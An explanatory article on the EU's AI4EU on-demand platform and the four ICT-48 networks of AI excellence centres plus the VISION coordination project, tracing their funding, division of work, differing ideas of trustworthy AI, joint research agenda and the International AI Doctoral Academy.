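# AI4EU and the ICT-48 networks of AI excellence centres

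## What were AI4EU and the ICT-48 networks, and how did the EU tie them together?

AI4EU was a European Union project that ran from January 2019 to December 2021. It built the first version of the European AI-on-demand platform, a website and tools for finding, sharing and testing AI resources such as datasets, models and tutorials. ICT-48 was a 2020 funding call of Horizon 2020, the EU's research programme at the time. Through it, the European Commission, the EU's executive, funded four networks of AI research centres (TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, ELISE and AI4Media) and a fifth project, VISION, to coordinate them. All five began in September 2020. The Commission meant the platform to be the networks' "backbone" and expected them to put their tools and results there for anyone to use.

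The Commission calls such a group a network of excellence, meaning a set of research centres that receive EU money to follow a common research agenda. Later calls added five more networks to the first four. The Commission's web page *Networks of Excellence* reports a total investment of over EUR 100 million and still gives the fragmentation of European research as the reason for it.

### Scattered research and two remedies

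That diagnosis goes back to the AI strategy of April 2018. The European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence for Europe* (2018) puts private investment in AI in 2016 at EUR 2.4 to 3.2 billion in Europe, against EUR 6.5 to 9.7 billion in Asia and EUR 12.1 to 18.6 billion in North America. Europe seemed much stronger in research. It had 32 of the 100 institutions with the most cited AI papers, while the United States had 30 and China had 15.

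The Commission concluded that Europe had good laboratories but that their work was poorly coordinated. The European Commission's *Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), drawn up with the member states, described AI investment in the EU as "low and fragmented". In the later ICT-48 call, the Commission said that the research itself also suffered from "fragmented and duplicated efforts". Funding and citation counts do not show how often European laboratories were repeating one another's work, however, and the call text contains no estimate. The member states agreed to map their national research centres in 2019, according to FDAnews' *EU Member States to Work Together to Boost AI* (2018), but by then the Commission had already chosen its remedies.

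In the 2018 strategy, the Commission planned to connect and strengthen AI research centres across Europe and to support an "AI-on-demand platform" open to all users (summarised in insideHPC, 2018). The networks were broadly meant to connect scattered people, and the platform to gather scattered software and data. Both drew on the EUR 1.5 billion that the Commission planned to spend on AI from Horizon 2020 between 2018 and 2020.

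### AI4EU

The AI4EU platform came before the networks. The Commission's call for it is listed as *Artificial Intelligence* in CORDIS, the EU's public database of research projects. The call offered up to EUR 20 million for a central point that would gather AI knowledge, algorithms and tools, help newcomers build AI into their applications, and connect to existing data portals and computing facilities. The platform was meant mainly for businesses, especially small firms and companies outside the technology sector.

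In *AI in Europe*, a set of slides from the Commission's robotics and AI unit for applicants, Cécile Huet listed "Scattered European S&T excellence" first among the problems to solve. She wrote that the Commission did not want a "pure monolithic technology platform" or a simple store of software and data. Applicants should instead link existing tools and build services on top of them. In the longer term, the platform was to become a central repository for AI resources from Horizon 2020 projects generally, and the Commission later made this a requirement in the ICT-48 call.

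Thales, a French technology company, led the winning consortium, which held its first meeting in Barcelona on 10 January 2019. EU Reporter's *#ArtificialIntelligence* (2019) lists 79 partners in 21 countries. University of Bologna's *AI4EU*, a project record kept by one of the partners, lists 80 and gives the EU contribution as EUR 19,999,997.38. The partners included universities such as Delft and the Sorbonne, national research bodies such as France's CNRS, and large companies such as Siemens, SAP, Orange and Allianz.

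Under the grant, the consortium promised a website, eight industrial pilots, research in five areas of AI, an observatory for AI ethics, grants to outside firms, a research agenda for Europe and a foundation to keep the platform going. By the end of 2021 the project had a community website with a catalogue of 89 AI assets, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*. On the platform, an AI asset is a catalogue entry that describes and links to a dataset, model, library or similar resource. The consortium had also built AI4EU Experiments (renamed AI-Builder in 2023), a tool for joining AI components into working pipelines.

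### The ICT-48 call

The Commission opened the competition for the networks on 11 July 2019 with a budget of EUR 50 million, according to Agence Europe's *EU mobilises €50 million for research on artificial intelligence* (2019). The call text, in CORDIS's *Towards a vibrant European network of AI excellence centres*, provided for up to four networks at about EUR 12 million each and one coordinating project at about EUR 2 million. Applicants could request other amounts, but the grants were very close to these figures. HumanE-AI-Net received EUR 11,996,875, according to CORDIS's Polish-language results page, *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*. VISION received EUR 1,998,910, according to *VISION*, a page from one of its partners, the Italian research foundation Fondazione Bruno Kessler (FBK).

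The networks held research and innovation actions, the standard EU grant for research projects. Their joint projects had to address one or more of four topics:

- the foundations of AI, such as learning and reasoning, together with methods for trusted AI (explainable, unbiased, safe, reliable, verifiable);
- the next generation of intelligent robots;
- advanced perception and interaction, both with people and with surroundings;
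- AI "at the edge", meaning AI that runs on local devices, and hardware for AI.

Trustworthy AI comes into the arrangement through the first topic. EU expert guidelines of 2019 define trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. In the call, the Commission described ethical and trustworthy AI as the "trademark" of AI made in Europe.

The Commission required leading scientists to head each network, industrial research teams to take part, and members to agree on a common research agenda and demonstrate progress in practical use cases. It also wanted staff exchanges, PhD programmes run jointly with industry, ways of turning new ideas into businesses, and cooperation with the EU's digital innovation hubs, which help firms adopt new technology. A network could pass up to 20% of its grant to outside organisations. Together, the four networks were to form a "virtual laboratory", a single point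 of access to European AI expertise.

VISION had a different type of grant, a coordination and support action, which pays for organising and connecting other projects rather than for research. The Commission wanted the grant holder to help the networks share the work of running events and exchanges, connect them with the platform and the wider AI community, and publicise their results. The grant holder also had to look for AI courses that universities could add to master's degrees outside computing.

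Linköping University (2020), which leads TAILOR, announced on 19 March 2020 that the Commission had chosen the networks. TAILOR works on the scientific foundations of trustworthy AI, HumanE-AI-Net on AI that collaborates with people, ELISE on machine learning and AI4Media on AI for the media. None of the four focuses mainly on robots or edge hardware.

### What the platform and the networks owed each other

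A short passage of the ICT-48 call, headed "Synergies with the AI-on-Demand platform", contains the terms of the link. They run in both directions.

The platform "should serve as the backbone of these networks". It would provide tools, algorithms, data and support services, including to researchers, and connect the networks with the wider community so that knowledge could spread and new collaborations could form.

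In return, the networks would enrich the platform with tools, skills and services until it became "the reference and quality label" for AI resources. The Commission specified that the tools, algorithms and resources the networks developed "will be made available to all via the AI-on-Demand platform". It also expected the whole call to produce a stronger platform and a community of senior experts willing to contribute to it.

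As written, this duty is broad, since it covers whatever the networks developed, but it is also vague. The call text sets no target number of assets, deadline, technical format or licence terms, and it reserves none of the EUR 12 million for preparing and uploading material. A network that kept its code on another site and added a catalogue entry with a link could reasonably say that it had complied. The Commission might well have agreed, given Huet's advice that the platform should link to existing tools.

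The clauses also bound the networks more tightly than AI4EU, because the Commission could use ICT-48 to set conditions only for projects applying under it. AI4EU, which had to supply the backbone, was already working under the earlier call, where the Commission had asked in general terms for cooperation with other relevant activities in the same work programme. According to EU Reporter, the AI4EU team intended from the start to work closely with "the future network of AI excellence centres". But the project that applicants were promising to build on was only six months old when the ICT-48 competition opened, and its consortium had planned to set up the platform that same year.

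The networks' objectives, as published on CORDIS, differ in how far they commit to using the AI4EU platform. HumanE-AI-Net undertook to share its research results with the European AI community "through the AI4EU platform and a Virtual Laboratory". ELISE made a narrower commitment to demonstrate "a fraction of their research" in use cases on AI4EU. Both were planning to use the platform of a project with a fixed end date. AI4Media's objective covers open calls, a PhD programme and use cases for the media sector, but does not mention the platform. These objectives are summaries, and the detailed work plans may have gone further.

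### The ICT-49 projects

ICT-49, a companion call in the same programme, is easily confused with ICT-48. ICT-48 projects did research and had to contribute their results to the platform, while the Commission funded ICT-49 projects specifically to add services to the platform and bring it users.

CORDIS's *Artificial Intelligence on demand platform* sets out the terms for ICT-49. Each project could receive about EUR 5 million, of which at least EUR 2 million had to go to small experiments by outside organisations, in grants of EUR 50,000 to 200,000. The Commission wanted projects to give special attention to small firms and low-tech sectors, and it required continuity with AI4EU. It therefore reserved money under ICT-49 for getting people to use the platform, but none under ICT-48 for adding content to it.

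Six projects won funding. Ideal-ist's *Artificial Intelligence on demand platform*, a guide to EU calls, names five of them: AI4Copernicus, AIPlan4EU, DIH4AI, StairwAI and I-NERGY. In a history of the platform, the AI-on-Demand Platform (2022) team wrote that the six projects were meant to build new services and the networks were meant to add their research outputs.

### Timeline

Sources differ on some of the dates. The AI-on-Demand Platform's *TAILOR* page gives the network's start as 1 September 2021, which is a year late, and its end as August 2023. The *H2020* page of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel (VUB) gives TAILOR's dates as 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024, the same as CORDIS gives for HumanE-AI-Net. AI4Media's *Final report on dissemination and communication activities* (2024) gives the same start date and a duration of 48 months. The 2023 end dates on some older pages probably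 reflect the original plan. HumanE-AI-Net was funded "initially for three years", according to idw's *HumanE-AI-Net* (2020), a notice from a German science news service.

For the years after AI4EU, the dates and sums below come from the AI-on-Demand Platform (2025).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 April 2018 | The Commission publishes its AI strategy, with plans for a platform and for stronger research centres |
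| 7 December 2018 | The Commission publishes the coordinated plan, with EUR 50 million for networks of research centres in 2020 |
| 1 January 2019 | AI4EU begins |
| 11 July 2019 | The Commission opens the ICT-48 call |
| March 2020 | News of the four winning networks |
| September 2020 | The four networks and VISION begin |
| 31 December 2021 | AI4EU ends |
| June 2022 | AI4Europe (EUR 9 million) takes over the platform's development for researchers |
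| January 2024 | DeployAI (EUR 28 million) begins work on the platform for industry and the public sector |
| 31 August 2024 | TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, AI4Media and VISION end |
| December 2025 | AI4Europe ends |

AI4EU and the networks therefore overlapped for only 16 months, from September 2020 to December 2021. This was the first third of the four years that the networks eventually ran, when they had the fewest finished results to share. The platform then had no central development project for the first five months of 2022, but the ICT-49 projects kept supporting it until AI4Europe began in June.

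## Who did what among the four networks, VISION and AI4EU?

The four networks split AI research by subject, and each had its own way of getting laboratories to collaborate. VISION organised contact between the networks. AI4EU built the platform, but its partners also did research and ethics work on subjects that the networks later took up.

| Project | Coordinator | Partners | Subject | Main way of working |
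|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAILOR | Linköping University, Sweden | 54 in 20 countries | Combining learning, optimisation and reasoning | Connectivity Fund for research visits and workshops |
| HumanE-AI-Net | DFKI, Germany | 53 in 21 countries | People and AI working together | Microprojects of one to four months |
| ELISE | Aalto University, Finland | 70, of which 23 "organising nodes" | Machine learning | PhD and postdoc programme |
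| AI4Media | CERTH, Greece | 30 | AI for media, society and democracy | Use cases and grants to outside teams |
| VISION | Leiden University, Netherlands | 9 | Coordination of the four networks | Regular meetings and working groups |
| AI4EU | Thales, France | 79 or 80 in 21 countries | The platform | Software development, pilots and research |

The partner numbers are not directly comparable. ELISE's 70 partners, as listed in its CORDIS *Periodic Reporting for period 3*, include associates. According to ELLIS's *ELISE*, associates joined events and the PhD programme and could claim travel costs, while the organising nodes had the formal duties. AI4Media's 30, from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, exclude 35 associate members, and TAILOR's 54 exclude about 100 laboratories in its wider network. Without associates, ELISE was the smallest of the four.

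### TAILOR

TAILOR's researchers set out to combine three branches of AI: learning (finding patterns in data), reasoning (drawing conclusions from explicitly stated knowledge) and optimisation (searching for the best of many options). In its project description, the Zurich University of Applied Sciences calls these "mostly-disjoint communities" that work on different aspects of trustworthy AI.

According to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 1*, the TAILOR team blamed some of the distrust of AI on heavy use of "black-box" methods that rely only on data. It also wrote that trustworthiness "can only be achieved" by integrating all three branches. This was a starting assumption rather than a finding, and the other networks did not organise their work around it. ELISE's researchers, for instance, also wanted explainable and trustworthy systems but concentrated on machine learning.

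TAILOR's Connectivity Fund paid for research visits of 1 to 12 months and for workshops. TAILOR's *Connectivity Fund* states that each visit had to be between a TAILOR laboratory and one outside the network, in either direction. Applicants needed an invitation from the host and evidence that they were active in AI research in Europe. Workshop hosts could be inside or outside TAILOR, but only participants from outside could receive money, according to Futurium's *Call for applications*. The fund took applications three times a year and closed after its last deadline on 30 April 2024, according to AI4Europe's *TAILOR Connectivity fund*.

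The pandemic held back this kind of exchange at first. TAILOR held no in-person project meetings in its first 18 months. Its members still published more than 100 articles in that time, but CORDIS lists only ">14" with authors from two or more partners. Most of the early papers therefore came from single partners, perhaps sometimes with outside co-authors. The share of joint papers is low for a network set up to connect laboratories, although 18 months is a short time for new collaborations to reach publication.

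### HumanE-AI-Net

DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, coordinated HumanE-AI-Net under Paul Lukowicz, who leads DFKI's work on embedded intelligence. The network continued an earlier project, HumanE AI. It brought AI researchers together with psychologists, social scientists and specialists in human-machine interaction, and its industrial partners included Airbus, Philips and Thales, according to idw.

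Most of HumanE-AI-Net's research took place in microprojects. Each required at least two partners, who typically worked together for one to four months on something tangible, such as a paper, dataset, demonstration or tutorial. They were then to share it through the AI4EU platform and elsewhere. Researchers from outside the consortium could take part. TAILOR's members, by contrast, could do much of their research without one another.

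In the first 18 months the partners began nearly 70 microprojects and produced 82 publications, including papers in *Nature* and *PNAS*, according to CORDIS. The network encouraged partners to bring activities from outside the project into their microprojects, so some of the 82 papers may have appeared anyway, though it is hard to tell how many.

The network also revised its research agenda to include a broader idea of trustworthiness, in which a system should meet technical specifications and people should also feel that they understand it and be comfortable trusting it. The technical requirement is still necessary because people can feel comfortable with an unreliable system. The network taught some of this material at a four-day course on human-centred AI in 2021, which 60 students attended in Berlin and 50 online.

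### ELISE

ELISE grew out of ELLIS, the European association centred on machine learning, and much of its work went into building up that association. Its best-known activity was the ELLIS PhD and postdoc programme, which recruited 434 people from over 8,000 applicants, against a target of 200. The programme had 296 senior scientists as advisers, from 132 institutions and companies in 17 countries. Candidates could choose an industry track, and more than 80 companies worked with the programme in some way.

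CORDIS credits all 434 recruits to ELISE, but the EU grant can have paid only a small part of their employment costs. Even if ELISE had spent its entire grant of about EUR 12 million on them, that would have been less than EUR 28,000 each, far too little for a doctorate lasting several years. The host institutions or other funders presumably paid most of the salaries, while ELISE helped with recruitment, training and travel. The number is good evidence that the programme attracted applicants, but weaker evidence of how many research posts the EU money created.

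ELISE also had a travel fund. It paid for senior researchers, postdocs and PhD students to visit other sites within the ELISE and ELLIS networks, whereas TAILOR's paid for visits between members and outsiders.

During the project, ELLIS grew from 34 local units in 2022 to 41, and from 11 research programmes in 2020 to 16. ELISE also supported 32 projects by small firms and set up shared data storage in Linz, with a small cluster of graphics processors. Its partners developed a commercial certificate for machine-learning systems. The doctoral programme continued under ELLIS after the grant ended in August 2024.

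### AI4Media

AI4Media's coordinator was CERTH, a Greek national research centre. Nine universities, nine research centres and twelve industrial partners made up the consortium. They worked in four areas, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* on the network:

- new machine-learning methods, including AI that runs on local devices;
- robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy;
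- analysis and creation of multimedia content;
- AI centred on people and society.

The partners tested the results in seven use cases, covering subjects such as news, games, content moderation and disinformation, and built 11 demonstrators. They also gave EUR 1 million to outside teams through two open calls, choosing 20 projects from more than 150 proposals. A separate exchange programme for junior researchers funded 88 visits. By the end, the network had more than 430 publications.

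AI4Media is the only network that the Commission funded for a particular industry, so the networks' subjects overlap more than the table suggests. The second of its four areas is close to TAILOR's work on trustworthy AI, the fourth is close to HumanE-AI-Net's work, and its machine-learning research overlaps with ELISE's. The teams did not necessarily repeat one another's work, since detecting a faked video and explaining a medical diagnosis are different problems even if both require robust, explainable models. But the networks would have needed to know what the others were doing, which was a major reason for having VISION.

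### VISION

VISION had to link the networks with one another and with the wider AI community, build ties with industry, develop a European approach to teaching AI skills and promote Europe as a place for AI research. Holger Hoos, a professor of machine learning at Leiden University, led it. CIIRC CTU's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation of Networks of AI* lists the other partners as DFKI, University College Cork, the Czech Technical University in Prague, FBK, Inria, TNO, PwC Italy and Thales.

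Among VISION's partners, DFKI handled exchange between researchers and industry, mainly through workshops on particular sectors. FBK worked on links between the networks and helped them manage the money they passed on to outside organisations. According to CORDIS, VISION planned a handbook to help with this, with templates for calls, contracts and evaluations.

For VISION's final year, from September 2023 to August 2024, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 3* describes this routine:

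| Meeting | How often |
|---|---|
| Coordinators of the projects | Quarterly |
| Project managers | Monthly |
| Communications staff | Monthly |
| Working group on academia and industry | Bimonthly |
| Working group on mapping European AI research and industry | Regularly |
| Working groups on the doctoral academy and joint research agenda | Occasionally |

In the same year, VISION led work on a common visual identity. Each network kept its own name and look but added a shared sign of "European excellence in trustworthy AI". VISION had planned a toolbox for a European AI brand early on, but the common identity became a priority only after a review at month 36. By then the networks had one year left, too little time for outsiders to learn to recognise a shared brand.

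VISION's grant was roughly 4% of the call's budget and covered nine partners for four years. FBK's share was about EUR 44,000 a year, perhaps enough for one junior post. The grant let VISION arrange meetings and prepare common materials, but VISION could not pay the networks to change their research plans, so joint work depended on their agreement.

### AI4EU's own research and ethics work

*Ethical Observatory Report* (Cortés and Scantamburlo, 2021) lists five research areas for AI4EU: explainable, verifiable, collaborative, integrative and physical AI. Most of these reappeared in the four networks. Explainable and verifiable AI are among the methods for trusted AI that the ICT-48 call asked for. Collaborative AI is close to HumanE-AI-Net's subject, and integrative AI, which joins different techniques in one system, is close to TAILOR's. Only physical AI, which includes robots, had no obvious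 successor. Because AI4EU started first, the networks mostly took over its subjects rather than competing for them. It is unclear how the teams divided the work while all the projects were running.

The ethics observatory was a separate part of AI4EU. The University of Venice and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center set it up in 2019 to follow the ethical, legal, social, economic and cultural effects of AI and explain them to the public. Between February 2020 and October 2021, its team published 119 items on the platform, including 56 articles and 26 summaries of reports.

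The observatory's working groups produced more original material. One group applied the EU's checklist for trustworthy AI to a Dutch bank's mortgage-scoring algorithm and studied the ethics of a self-driving shuttle in Milan. Another listed about 100 university courses that covered AI ethics. A third helped design a survey of 4,000 people in eight European countries in June 2021. About 60% of respondents approved of AI and 10% disapproved, but only around 30% had heard of the EU's ethics guidelines. The survey predates ChatGPT by more than a year, so opinions may have changed a lot since.

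The observatory's team had contact with TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net and AI4Media. In 2020 it also trained the staff of an "AI4Media pilot", which was one of AI4EU's own industrial pilots and not the network. The AI4Media network later set up a similar observatory with a narrower subject, AI in the media.

The clearest recorded friction was between AI4EU's observatory and the teams building the platform. Cortés and Scantamburlo wrote that the developers had not always taken the observatory's requirements into account. The observatory had planned to publish weekly, but its output fell "drastically" from early 2021 as the platform moved to a new version. That summer, only a small group of mainly technical staff had access to it.

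### CLAIRE, ELLIS and the shared partners

Two associations of laboratories were behind much of this work. CLAIRE covers all of AI and had more than 350 member groups and institutes in 2020. ELLIS concentrates on machine learning. CLAIRE wrote that the open letter calling for ELLIS had "inspired our vision". It also reported that many researchers supported both associations and that the two had agreed to press for shared computing facilities.

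ELISE came from ELLIS and TAILOR from CLAIRE. Leiden University's *Major win for CLAIRE in 50 million euro round of “seed funding”* (2020) describes all four networks except ELISE as led by CLAIRE. This probably means that people active in CLAIRE ran them, since the formal coordinators were universities and research institutes. The claim fits TAILOR well, as Ana Paiva of the University of Lisbon helped lead both, but it fits HumanE-AI-Net less well, because that network presented itself as a close partner of both associations. Leiden was also Hoos's employer and had an interest in the success it was announcing.

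The link between CLAIRE and VISION is much firmer. Hoos chaired CLAIRE's board, and CLAIRE describes VISION as "fundamentally based on" its own vision and objectives. Through VISION, the head of CLAIRE was therefore coordinating ELISE, a network that had come out of ELLIS. This could have put ELISE at a disadvantage, and TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, VISION and CLAIRE organised the first three industry workshops without it. But two VISION partners, Inria and the Czech Technical University, had ties to ELLIS, and the Czech university was also an organising node of ELISE. ELISE and TAILOR later led the networks' joint research agenda, which suggests that the two camps could cooperate.

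Other organisations also had more than one role. Thales led AI4EU and was a partner in both VISION and HumanE-AI-Net. University College Cork was in AI4EU and VISION, while DFKI coordinated HumanE-AI-Net and helped VISION coordinate all four networks. These overlaps gave VISION people who had worked on the platform and in the networks, and Thales and Cork could still use that knowledge after AI4EU ended. However, some of the coordinators were in effect coordinating themselves, which made them less likely to press a network that was slow to cooperate.

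### Documented duplication

There is no known open dispute between the four networks, though projects have little reason to mention one in reports to their funder. The best-documented duplication involves VISION. The European Court of Auditors (2024) found that the EU had paid for three uncoordinated taxonomies of AI (classifications of its types). VISION produced one, the European Institute of Innovation and Technology another, and the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, the third. VISION's was probably the paper that CORDIS lists as "Towards classification of European AI research and innovation topics".

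The auditors were criticising the Commission, although their example was, awkwardly, a project meant to reduce fragmentation. VISION's job was to coordinate four networks, and it had no authority over other EU bodies. The auditors wrote that no EU body or committee coordinated AI projects when they were planned, carried out or evaluated. They did not say what the three taxonomies cost or how much their contents overlapped, so the case is better evidence of poor oversight than of serious waste.

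The European Commission (2024) replied that it monitors and coordinates projects through ADRA, a partnership with the AI, data and robotics industry, and through Adra-e, an EU-funded project that supports the partnership. Its reply on this point does not mention the taxonomies. ADRA was less than three years old when the Commission replied, so it could not have coordinated the projects that the Commission chose in 2020. *EU missed artificial intelligence targets due to Horizon Europe delay, auditors find* (Science|Business, 2024) reports that the Commission rejected the auditors' call for better tracking of AI funding as too expensive and burdensome. The Commission also refused to set AI-specific performance targets, arguing that the technology was changing too quickly for them to stay relevant.

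## What did the networks do together on trustworthy AI?

Together, the networks wrote a research agenda, ran workshops with industry and the public sector, and founded a doctoral academy. They did most of their research on trustworthy AI separately, and each network had its own idea of what makes a system trustworthy.

### Four ideas of trustworthiness

TAILOR's researchers thought AI had to combine learning, optimisation and reasoning to be trusted. In CORDIS's *Foundations of Trustworthy AI*, they ask how a radiologist can trust a system that analyses medical images, or how a passenger can trust a self-driving car. A model that has only learned patterns from data may usually be right even though no one can check why. Explicit rules and planning should make such a system easier to inspect and let its designers limit what it does.

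The TAILOR network produced a handbook of trustworthy AI and a research roadmap. According to TAILOR, one part of the project studied six dimensions of trustworthiness and linked each to the network's foundational research. *What's happening in AI?*, a news page on the AI-on-demand platform (AIoD), names Michela Milano and Marc Schoenauer as the roadmap's main authors. AIoD also reports that the network planned to update the roadmap regularly, continue it after TAILOR ended and open it to researchers from other branches of AI.

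HumanE-AI-Net's broader definition also depends on whether people feel they understand a system and can trust it. According to CORDIS, this applies to society as a whole as well as to individuals. The network concluded that it needed a new research method combining AI with social science and the study of how people use computers, and it released some datasets as a first step.

ELISE's *Creating a European AI Powerhouse* (2021) sets out the network's aim of AI that is technically advanced, robust in use and aligned with social values. Its partners developed a certificate for supervised machine learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answer. CORDIS's *European Learning and Intelligent Systems Excellence* describes it as the first commercial certificate for such systems. A white paper on certifying machine-learning applications accompanies the certificate.

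Futurium's *The AI4Media Strategic Research Agenda on AI for the Media Industry* presents AI4Media's work on robustness, fairness, explainability and privacy as a way to make media technology fit democratic and ethical values. Robustness against attack is especially important for detecting deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), because forgers can adapt their fakes to evade detectors. The network developed new detection methods, and the European Commission reports that a deepfake detection service was in use during the wars in Ukraine and the Middle East, but does not say how accurate the service was.

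TAILOR's and ELISE's positions conflict. If trustworthiness requires reasoning as well as learning, no certificate can show that a model that only learns from data is trustworthy. ELISE's position seems more plausible for narrow tasks. An inspector can run an image classifier on new, representative data and count its mistakes, whatever method its developers used. TAILOR has a better case for systems that must act in situations unlike any they were tested in, because past accuracy is a poor guide there. Even in those situations, explicit rules can be wrong or incomplete. Researchers could test TAILOR's claim by comparing hybrid and purely learned systems on the same tasks, but there is no known joint study of this kind.

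The networks' other differences are mostly complementary. A hospital buying a diagnostic system would want to know whether the model is accurate (ELISE's concern), whether doctors understand it well enough to notice its errors (HumanE-AI-Net's), and whether someone could deliberately fool it (AI4Media's). These concerns conflict only if someone treats one kind of evidence as sufficient.

### The joint research agenda

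Each of the four networks wrote its own research agenda, as the ICT-48 call required. TAILOR and ELISE also led work on an additional joint agenda, with VISION's support. CORDIS's *Value and Impact through Synergy, Interaction and coOperation* describes the joint agenda as an overview of the networks' research interests that complements their separate agendas. An overview can include all four ideas of trustworthiness without choosing between them.

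Representatives of the networks and the Commission formally launched the agenda in Brussels on 4 July 2023. Linden's *Insights from the Adra SRIDA deep-dive Workshop* describes the event as more of a working meeting. Participants discussed where AI and robotics should be in five and ten years, then turned to large AI models and Europe's role in generative AI. The text may not have been final, because the AIoD platform announced a "first version" only on 14 September, in *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). By then two newer networks, ELSA and euROBIN, had joined the original four as authors.

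The 2024 version contains nine research challenges. The European Commission names two of them in its summary: accelerating research and innovation with AI and robotics, and building the technical foundations of trustworthy AI. It also describes safe, reliable and trustworthy foundation models as a new priority. Foundation models, such as those behind chatbots, are large models that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks.

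The networks wanted to study how foundation models affect AI research and how to make these models comply with regulation. Older ideas of trustworthiness are harder to apply to foundation models. A certificate for an image classifier can cover one task and one kind of data, but the developer of a foundation model cannot test every use that other companies will find for it.

#### From the joint agenda to ADRA's

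The agenda's clearest route to influence was through ADRA, the Commission's partner association, which writes its own research agenda. *Actionable recommendations and support for updating the SRIDA* (Heintz, Linden and Geurts, 2023) describes ADRA's agenda as the intended "principal inspiration" for the Commission's Horizon Europe work programme, which sets the topics of EU research calls.

In early June 2023, ADRA published a ten-page outline of its own agenda and asked several groups for comments, including the networks, whose joint agenda it particularly wanted to take into account. On 5 July, the day after the networks' own event, ADRA brought together more than 30 invited people in Brussels, including network representatives working on the joint agenda, people from the AI-on-demand platform and Commission officials. The participants divided the writing into six themes, with drafts due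 by the end of August. ADRA published its agenda in November.

The Commission calls the joint agenda a "significant contribution" to ADRA's agenda, but the visible link in the text is small. *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027* (Heintz, Belbachir and Curry, 2024) refers readers to the joint agenda's web page in a "see also" footnote about the technical foundations of AI.

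The overlap in people is stronger evidence. Fredrik Heintz of Linköping University led the editing of ADRA's agenda, and the contributors included Samuel Kaski of Aalto University, Paul Lukowicz of DFKI and Yiannis Kompatsiaris of CERTH. The institutions that coordinated the four networks therefore each had someone working on the agenda. This makes it likely that the networks' ideas reached ADRA, but hard to tell how much the joint document added to what these people would have written anyway.

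TAILOR's central idea reached ADRA's agenda. In the agenda, Heintz and colleagues expect that Europe will need hybrid methods, which combine neural networks with explicit reasoning, for trustworthy AI. They argue mainly that regulation will require guarantees about how systems behave. That is a reason to want hybrid methods to work, but it doesn't show that they provide better guarantees in practice.

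The networks' new priority on foundation models and ADRA's interest in them were probably both responses to the rapid spread of ChatGPT and similar systems since late 2022. ADRA is unlikely to have picked up the topic from the 2024 version, because trustworthy general-purpose AI was already one of the six themes at its meeting in July 2023.

ADRA's editors also doubted that networks could build such systems. They wrote that "loose federations" would probably never match a centralised effort to develop a large language model, because coordination would make the work too expensive and slow. This limitation is serious, but it matters less for the networks' stated priority, because separate laboratories can test models for safety or study the effects of regulation without training a large model together, if they have enough access to the models and to computing power.

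### Workshops with industry and the public sector

The Theme Development Workshops each brought AI researchers together with organisations from one sector to agree on research problems and plan further work. TAILOR, HumanE-AI-Net, VISION and CLAIRE ran the first three:

- AI in the public sector;
- future mobility;
- AI for future healthcare.

VISION planned a template of good practice so that the networks could run more workshops in their own areas, according to CORDIS.

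The results went mainly into TAILOR's roadmap, which combined academic material from the network's research teams with some of the applied research directions from the workshops. TAILOR's team expected the roadmap to contribute to a Europe-wide research agenda. The workshops thus gave hospitals, public bodies and companies an indirect way to influence EU research priorities. Their suggestions had to get through TAILOR's roadmap and then ADRA's drafting, and the drafters could drop or generalise them at either stage.

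A later workshop dealt with trusted AI itself. VISION dates it to 13 September 2023, one day before the platform announced the joint agenda, so it came too late to influence the first version but could have informed the revision.

The networks also addressed the general public. On 22 April 2021, the day after the Commission proposed its AI regulation, they and VISION held a morning of online talks on European AI. In a poll reported in AIhub's *European Vision for AI 2021* (2021), 70% of the audience thought Europe would "probably" or "absolutely" lead in trustworthy, human-centred AI. People who attend such an event are probably more optimistic about European AI than most, so the result is a poor guide to wider opinion.

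### The International AI Doctoral Academy

All four networks and VISION founded the International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA), on the initiative of AI4Media and VISION. By February 2021, AI4Media had completed a plan for the academy's organisation and teaching, *IAIDA organisation and curriculum design* (2021). Pitas's *International AI Doctoral Academy (AIDA)* (2021) reports that the academy opened on 3 November that year with 67 members. Fifty were universities, and the rest were research institutes and companies.

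AIDA is a non-profit organisation that offers courses, summer schools and shared teaching materials for PhD students and postdocs. The Commission also credits it with a standard AI curriculum for PhDs. Its aims include coordinating training among its partners and helping universities share materials, according to AI4Media's *AIDA* (2023). This differs from the ELLIS PhD programme, which recruits researchers.

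By August 2024, AIDA had 80 members, 160 lecturers, 243 students and 82 courses, according to CORDIS's *A European Excellence Centre for Media, Society and Democracy*. A year later, Efi P (2025), in *Call for Fall 2025 / Winter 2026 AIDA course or seasonal school proposals*, gave these totals for the previous four years:

| Activity | Number | Registrants |
|---|---|---|
| Short courses | 55 | More than 3,500, including semester courses |
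| Semester courses | 44 | Included above |
| Summer schools | 14 | 700 |

That is about 35 registrants per course and 50 per summer school. Registrants far outnumber the 243 AIDA students, perhaps because people registered for several courses or many were not AIDA students. Neither figure shows how many people completed a course, or how many of the courses would have existed without AIDA. Still, the academy is probably the networks' most lasting joint result. All four networks contributed to it, outsiders have used it, and it was still recruiting lecturers a year after the networks' grants ended.

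### Joint and separate results

The Commission credits the first four networks with a combined total of close to 4,000 scientific publications, which does not measure how much they worked together. AI4Media's final count was just over 430, so the other three must have produced about 3,500 if the two figures use the same definition. That would be a large increase on the early output of TAILOR and HumanE-AI-Net. ELISE may account for much of the difference, or the Commission may have counted papers more generously.

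Few of TAILOR's early articles had authors from more than one partner, though more than 50 appeared in venues the team considered top-level. A paper by two TAILOR partners is also not a joint result of TAILOR and ELISE.

There is no known count of papers written across networks. Researchers could roughly estimate the number by searching for publications that credit more than one of the four grants, since EU-funded authors must acknowledge their funding. This would overstate collaboration somewhat, because one laboratory could belong to two networks and credit both grants for its own work.

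The Commission's list of success stories has a similar problem, because it does not show that any of the results needed cooperation between networks. The list includes the deepfake detection service, better breast cancer prognosis, a chatbot for migrants and the handbook of trustworthy AI. These may well be useful results, but the handbook was TAILOR's and deepfakes were AI4Media's subject.

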